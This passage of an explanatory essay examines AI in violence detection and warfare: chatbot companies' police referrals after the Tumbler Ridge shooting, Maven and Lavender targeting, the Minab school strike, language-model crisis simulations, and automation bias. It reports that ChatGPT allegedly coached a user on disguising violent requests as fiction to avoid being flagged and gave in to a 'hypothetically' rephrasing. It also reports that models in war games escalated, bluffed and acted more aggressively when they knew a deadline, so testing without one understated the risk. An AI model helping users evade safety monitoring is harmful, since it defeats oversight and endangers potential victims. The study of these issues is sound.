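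OpenAI admits all of this, but other details come from journalists. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the first account, and that some recommended telling the police but leaders overruled them. Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones* read large parts of Van Rootselaar's chat history, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises what he found. She told ChatGPT about the ban, and it advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". It later refused to describe a shotgun attack on a college campus, then did so when she added the word "hypothetically". OpenAI didn't answer when Follman asked whether its software ever flagged the second account.

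In the lawsuits, victims and relatives also accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI denies this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively, and that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of the shooter's requests and urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. OpenAI adds that she complained about the newer versions, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot that refuses 1,800 requests may still answer some that it shouldn't.

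The case supports part of the argument for machine detection. Software picked out one account among those of hundreds of millions of users, and people then decided not to alert the police, who might have acted. But this is another case chosen with hindsight, like the closed accounts of Lee Rigby's killer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked as alarming that June and belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If Follman is right, detection also became harder once the user learned from her ban that OpenAI was watching.

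### From a plan to a risk

OpenAI has since loosened its referral rule. O'Leary explains that staff no longer need to find all of "the target, means, and timing" in a chat, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing them. She says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, describes how a referral now comes about.

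1. Automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

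Both rules use the words "imminent" and "credible", but the old rule applied them to a plan and the new one applies them to a risk. The new rule is therefore more likely to catch someone like Van Rootselaar, but it is harder to apply consistently. A reviewer can point to the messages that make up a plan, but risk is a judgement about a person, and two careful reviewers may disagree about it.

According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the revision seems to have begun before the shooting. A looser rule helps with old cases only if someone reviews the accounts that staff banned under the stricter one, and the letter doesn't mention any such review.

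### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't publish the information outsiders most need to judge the referrals: how many accounts the software flagged, what the police found, and how many of the people were harmless. Nobody can calculate precision without those outcomes. To estimate sensitivity, OpenAI would also have to count attackers who had used ChatGPT but whom it never referred.

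OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots", and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in detention before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so the company's main example isn't one of the 200.

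The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the referral was seriously flawed, whether or not he is guilty. Without the replies, investigators can't tell whether a threat was written for a crime story that ChatGPT had just suggested.

OpenAI is more precise about other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for data. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will include. The report would be most useful if it gave the outcome of every referral. Outside experts could also reread a random sample of the cases that staff decided not to refer, which would show whether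 the rule was missing people who should have been referred.

### Anthropic's referrals

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on news reports to describe two referrals by Anthropic. In one, a Claude user said on a Friday in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and told San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested him by early September.

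Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both referrals look reasonable given what the reviewers could see, since each user had named a target and claimed to have a gun. But it is hard to judge whether the referrals were correct. A threat can be a crime in itself, so police might count the Florida arrest as a success even if the woman would never have fired a shot. Anyone publishing a precision figure would have to specify whether a "correct" referral means a planned attack, a criminal threat or just a person in need of help.

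Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may disclose, but not who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold. OpenAI publishes more. It has made its stages and criterion public and released one quarterly total. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to compare their error rates.

### Who else a lower threshold would catch

A lower threshold might save lives, but the extra referrals would on average be less likely to involve a real attacker than the existing ones, because reviewers already refer the clearest cases. The figures in this table are invented.

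| | Stricter rule | Looser rule | Added by loosening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People referred | 200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Would have attacked | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless | 180 | 1,970 | 1,790 |
| Precision | 10% | 1.5% | About 0.6% |

In this example, loosening the rule adds 179 referrals of harmless people for each extra attacker referred. Most people would probably accept that if a referral led to a short conversation with a nurse and an officer, and that conversation usually prevented the attack. They would be much less likely to accept it if each referral led to an armed raid or weeks in a cell. A chatbot company can decide whether to refer someone, but not how the police in another country will respond.

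The harmless people reported would include novelists, people venting about a boss or an ex, and people who are mentally ill. Fiction is especially difficult to judge. Attackers can disguise their plans as stories if reviewers discount fiction, as ChatGPT allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to do, but reviewers who take it seriously will report writers. For someone who is mentally ill, a police visit may itself be dangerous. Van Dort notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law journal article on the case, that the arrival of police can startle people and lead to serious harm.

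Companies can also respond in milder ways than calling the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures do less harm than a police call when the alarm is false, but a user can get round a pause by switching to another chatbot. Alerting relatives is also risky because they may be the intended victims. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother, and the Brazilian farmer's alleged target was his son.

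Some users would also stop confiding in chatbots, much as some readers stopped looking up terrorism on Wikipedia. People who only needed to talk would lose an outlet, and the software would have less to detect.

### The therapist's duty to warn

Psychotherapists have faced the same choice for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

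In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. American law doesn't normally require people to protect strangers from one another, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. California's legislature later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Many other states adopted some version of the duty.

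OpenAI told the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it has no such duty, Bot Mutiny reports. The comparison with therapists is weak in some ways, because a therapist has met the patient, has trained for years and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers. But OpenAI's staff read this user's conversations and considered whether to call the police, which is close to the judgement that *Tarasoff* asks a therapist to make. Even if judges extended the duty to chatbot companies, it might not cover Tumbler Ridge unless the chats pointed to particular victims. OpenAI's new rule, which doesn't require a stated target, goes further than California requires of therapists.

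A legal duty to warn can also increase the violence it is meant to prevent. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists and estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have avoided treatment or kept quiet, and therapists may have avoided treating them. This is one study, and states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths. The original case is another reason, because the police had already heard about Poddar and let him go.

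### The lawsuits

By September 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the newest 30 on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued as well (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

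OpenAI wants the federal court in California to dismiss the cases. It argues that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*) and that it had no duty to tell the police. Altman had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't done so. The two positions are compatible, since people can regret failing to do something that the law didn't require.

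On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs fully sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons. As of 7 December, no ruling had been reported on whether the cases can go ahead. OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

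A ruling that companies have a duty would probably increase referrals sharply. A company that missed an attacker could face dozens of claims, whereas someone the police visited unnecessarily would rarely sue.

### Making reports compulsory

Legislators could settle the question without waiting for the courts. According to Van Dort, neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to report the account. The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies to give the government their customers' messages. It allows them to do so, but doesn't require it, if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It's also unclear whether the act covers chatbots, because Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

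Van Dort proposes a duty modelled on American child-protection law. That law requires companies that learn of child sexual exploitation on their services to report it to a national tipline, which passes the reports to the police. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Under her plan, companies would send serious threats flagged by their software to a tipline, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. She points out that EU law already requires large platforms to report content that suggests a serious threat to life. British Columbia's attorney general has asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

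Handing the decision to independent experts would spare companies a judgement they are poorly placed to make, and a single tipline could collect the outcomes that nobody publishes now. But violent messages are harder to judge than images of child abuse, which are illegal whoever has them, because a message may be a plan, fiction or an expression of a passing mood. If the law fined companies for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, they would send almost everything, and the experts would have to read it all. Van Dort accepts that her proposal might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly imminent.

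The child-protection law also requires companies only to report the illegal material they find, not to search for it. Under a similar law on threats, a company could avoid having to report by scanning less. Requiring companies to scan would close that loophole, but American courts might then treat the scanning as a government search, which normally needs a warrant.

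## What AI targeting has done in war

Police can ask questions before acting on a chatbot company's report about a user, but in war an alert may lead to a missile strike without anyone questioning the people at the target. Armed forces have used AI to find targets for about nine years. Governments keep most of the records secret, so the evidence on whether AI targeting spares civilians comes mainly from journalists, leaks and groups that count the dead.

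### From drone footage to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google pulled out of the project in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the project's two main parts, a set of algorithms that recognise objects in images and the Maven Smart System, which brings many sources of information together on one screen and is used to plan strikes.

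1. Drones, satellites and radar collect images and signals. Software trained on earlier footage marks things such as vehicles in them.
2. The system combines these detections with written reports and intelligence databases. It can follow a vehicle or work out the daily routine at a building.
3. The software proposes a target and helps to choose a weapon.
4. Intelligence officers check that the target is what the file describes. Planners estimate how many civilians the strike might kill, and a lawyer advises on whether it would be legal.
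5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. After the strike, analysts study new images to assess the damage.

Maven can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But each step relies on the one before, so if the file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, the lawyer will assess the legality of attacking a barracks.

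Because a person approves each strike, Maven is a decision-support system and falls outside Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon. The treaty under discussion at the UN wouldn't cover it either.

Large language models are now used alongside image recognition. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026. The two accounts may differ mainly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it. Language models also make a kind of mistake that is harder to spot. An analyst can see from a picture that a "missile launcher" is a bus, but has to read all ten intelligence reports to check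 a summary of them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars, which records civilian harm in wars, and the news site The Intercept compared alleged US strikes there in the two years before and the two years after that date. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the third row is derived from them.

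| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the number killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 19 of the 54 additional deaths were due to deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance would produce a difference of about this size roughly one time in four.

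The rules for strikes had also become looser. In spring 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. After the change, lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes.

The first big increase in strikes came before Maven arrived, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the software. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the roughly nine months after Trump's declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, according to a 2019 report in SpaceWar. That is about 45 a year, close to the 47 Amnesty counted in 2018, Maven's first full year there. Strikes did become much more frequent in early 2019.

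*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of these figures. They also don't show that Maven increased harm, and looser rules could have hidden an improvement in accuracy.

The early software was poor. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes below 10%. The Intercept, which cites these figures, doesn't say that they apply to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

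Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It could settle much of the argument by using its own records to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

### A car near Barisha

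In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American cameras were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

The men in the vehicle said they were farm workers going home from an olive press. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

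If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A test of object recognition would have counted the detection as a success. Better detection can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if soldiers are quick to assume that anything near a target is hostile.

The US military didn't publicly link particular strikes to Maven until 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed or injured one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

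### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used AI to choose targets on a much larger scale in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His article *A mass assassination factory* (2023) describes the Gospel, which recommends buildings to bomb. *Lavender* (2024), based on his interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that rates how likely each person in Gaza is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It uses clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often.

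According to these officers, Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were connected to the groups. The army then approved the list for general use. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man. For a junior fighter, they could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a man on the list arrived at his family's home.

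If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list, or 10%. Checking that the target was a man would have caught very few of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly flagged were presumably men too. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. By comparison, more than 99% of alerts from London's street cameras are correct, and an officer who receives one only starts a conversation.

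The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing sources of intelligence, and said that analysts independently check that each target is lawful. But in a recorded talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of data science in its signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. His team ranked people by how closely they resembled known members and then chose a threshold. His account is close to what Abraham's sources describe, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second or 90% figures, which still depend on those sources, whom outsiders can't question.

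In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the army had greatly increased its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI, partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. An intelligence officer told its reporters that the system had attached a spreadsheet of about 1,000 names, titled "finals" in Arabic, to people's files as if it were evidence against them. The names belonged to students taking exams. The officer caught the error but worried that others had been missed.

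Later that year the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database from May 2025. It listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. On those figures, about 17% of the dead were fighters, though the true share is probably higher because Israel couldn't name every fighter it killed. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are accurate, they can't be used to separate the effect of the software from the effect of rules that let officers knowingly kill 15 civilians to reach one junior fighter.

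### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had begun sending the children home, but many parents hadn't arrived yet. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. Experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to have in this war.

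The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building had been part of that base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces had hit the school by mistake. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as military.

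Satellite images of the Minab school showed a sports field, separate entrances and walls painted blue and pink. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems didn't share information properly. The main targeting database never included the changes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the targeting platform had repeatedly warned officers to re-verify old intelligence, and that they ignored the warnings for "expediency".

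Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources also blamed humans. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's full investigation, which the government hadn't released. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the findings, in which the failures included heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and rushed targeting. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

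All of these accounts could be true. If the database listed a naval building, software that relied on that entry could recommend the building as a target, and an officer who trusted the file could approve it. The same kind of mistake happened without modern AI in 1999, when the CIA used old maps and US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. I think the evidence suggests Minab was a failure of data and checking, which AI may have made more likely by speeding up the work. If CNN's sources are right, the software also gave a useful warning, and people overruled it.

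The Pentagon had fewer people to catch such a mistake than it once did. In 2025 it ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Officials cited in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

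Associated Press (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the strike on the school, the US government had neither accepted blame nor published its findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the strike "correlated with a US strike". A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike on the school was a war crime.

### Whether people can check fast enough

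On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, and critics at the hearing warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

This depends partly on how many people the military assigns to checking. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new satellite images of each one. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 83 analysts. The two US agencies that supply target data and satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military headquarters, so they might well manage it if commanders were willing to wait for the checks before striking. The case for skipping a check is much stronger for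 a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone the next day, than for a fixed target such as a building, which will usually still be there.

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. The commentary objects that no rule requires the military to pause after grave harm to civilians, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A pause after Minab could have given analysts time to look for other old entries in the database.

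### What defenders of AI targeting can show

Some of supporters' claims for military AI have better evidence than others. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Arkin goes further, arguing that machines could one day follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers.

The public data on identification don't support this claim. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Newer software is probably better. A system less accurate than human analysts can still be useful if it looks at footage that nobody would otherwise watch and a person checks what it finds.

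The evidence on speed is stronger. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that a US Army unit using Maven did targeting work with about 20 people that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system therefore saves labour, but whether it also protects civilians depends on how the army uses the freed staff, some of whom could check targets.

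Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) suggests using AI directly to protect civilians. For example, software could recognise a hospital's markings, or warn a pilot that people have walked into the target area since the planners last looked. A program that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the playground in Minab. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This use is promising because a false alert only takes up some of an analyst's time, while a correct one could save a school. I know of no published trial that measures how many civilians such tools save.

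Defence against missiles and drones is the best case for automation, because people would have only seconds to do the calculations themselves and a rocket in flight has no civilians on board. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground. The Israeli army says the system intercepts about 90% of the rest, although some outside analysts have disputed its earlier figures. The task is harder when friendly aircraft are nearby. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

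In Ukraine, AI helps guide small attack drones in the last part of their flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot has usually picked the target already, so the software only has to keep following it. The software works much less well when it has to find targets itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

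### Language models as national leaders

Language models can also advise on whether to escalate a war. Researchers have tested how the models might behave by having them play national leaders in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models in three simulated scenarios. One started calmly, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences, and the researchers scored how far the countries had escalated.

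All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no obvious cause, and they tended to build up arms even in the calm scenario. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 trained to predict text but without the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe. Its explanation for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now very old, and no army would ask that version for advice. The study's most useful finding was that the escalation was hard to predict.

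Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

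In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some of it was accidental, because the rules sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen. The models could give ground or surrender, but none did, even when losing badly. They also bluffed and tried to work out what their opponent believed.

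Deadlines changed the results greatly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all of them. When it knew which turn a game would end on, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of the time. Anyone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

Payne's experiment doesn't show that these models would start a nuclear war if they advised a real president. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nobody would die, and the scenarios were designed to put them under pressure. The experiment included only 21 games. No human players faced the same crises, so it is hard to say how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

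Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using older models. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The humans and the models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulation. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. An army that wanted a cautious adviser therefore couldn't rely on telling the model to be cautious, and would have to test what it recommended.

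## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Most rules on AI in policing and war require a person to approve what the software proposes, on the assumption that this person will usually notice when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, and police forces and armies have tested it unintentionally.

How much a reviewer can notice depends first on the time available. The imagined system that looked for 500 plotters among 50 million people raised about 50,000 alerts. Checking them for 20 minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. Checking them for 20 seconds each, the time Israeli officers reportedly spent on a name from Lavender, would take about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one person. A human reviews every alert in both cases, but only the longer check leaves time to look beyond the software's own summary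 and find out, for example, where someone was last Tuesday.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment on automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that pointed out when a gauge needed attention, and were told that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

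Professionals made the same mistakes in a related study of airline pilots (Mosier and colleagues, 1998). Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that hadn't been there.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short briefing might therefore lead a sceptical officer to trust AI too much, though the study compared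 people with different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone. It also couldn't reproduce the pressure of a real decision to shoot.

Reviewers can also add bias by applying their scepticism unevenly. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. People who saw a computer's risk score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse than the computer alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

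More recent experiments use language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice and scored 85% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. Their scores would probably have fallen much further if they had accepted every error, so it seems they caught many of them, but the course didn't fully protect them.

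### When a reviewer makes things worse

Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues combined more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss occurred in decision-making tasks and where the AI was better than the person, but where the person was better, the pair did better than either alone.

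Careful review can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 alerts are correct, and a reviewer rejects 20 alerts, including six of the ten wrong ones. The reviewer has rejected 14 correct alerts and accepted four wrong ones, for a total of 18 mistakes. Accepting every alert would have led to ten.

| | Police act on every alert | Reviewer can reject alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct alerts acted on | 90 | 76 |
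| Correct alerts rejected | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong alerts acted on | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Total mistakes | 10 | 18 |

This reviewer is much better than chance at picking out wrong alerts but still nearly doubles the number of mistakes. Whether that is a bad result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong alert puts an innocent person in a cell, and rejecting a correct one delays a shoplifter's arrest by a month, the reviewer is well worth having. Most of the experiments count both kinds of mistake equally, so they can't settle whether police or soldiers should have a reviewer.

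### Faces on a screen

Most people are bad at comparing the faces of strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues showed people a photograph beside the eight most similar faces that a program had found, and asked whether any of them was the same person. Students got about half of these decisions wrong, as did passport officers who used the software at work, however long they had used it. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. The software makes the task harder than an ordinary comparison because it searches a huge file for the strangers who look most alike.

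The early London trials of live facial recognition provide a rare count of the errors reviewers caught. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six deployments and reported in 2019 that the system had raised 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 dismissals were right, officers caught 16 of the 30 known errors, slightly more than half. London's current software makes far fewer errors, but officers don't clearly catch a larger share of them. In the year to September 2025, the software wrongly flagged ten people, and officers did not stop four of them.

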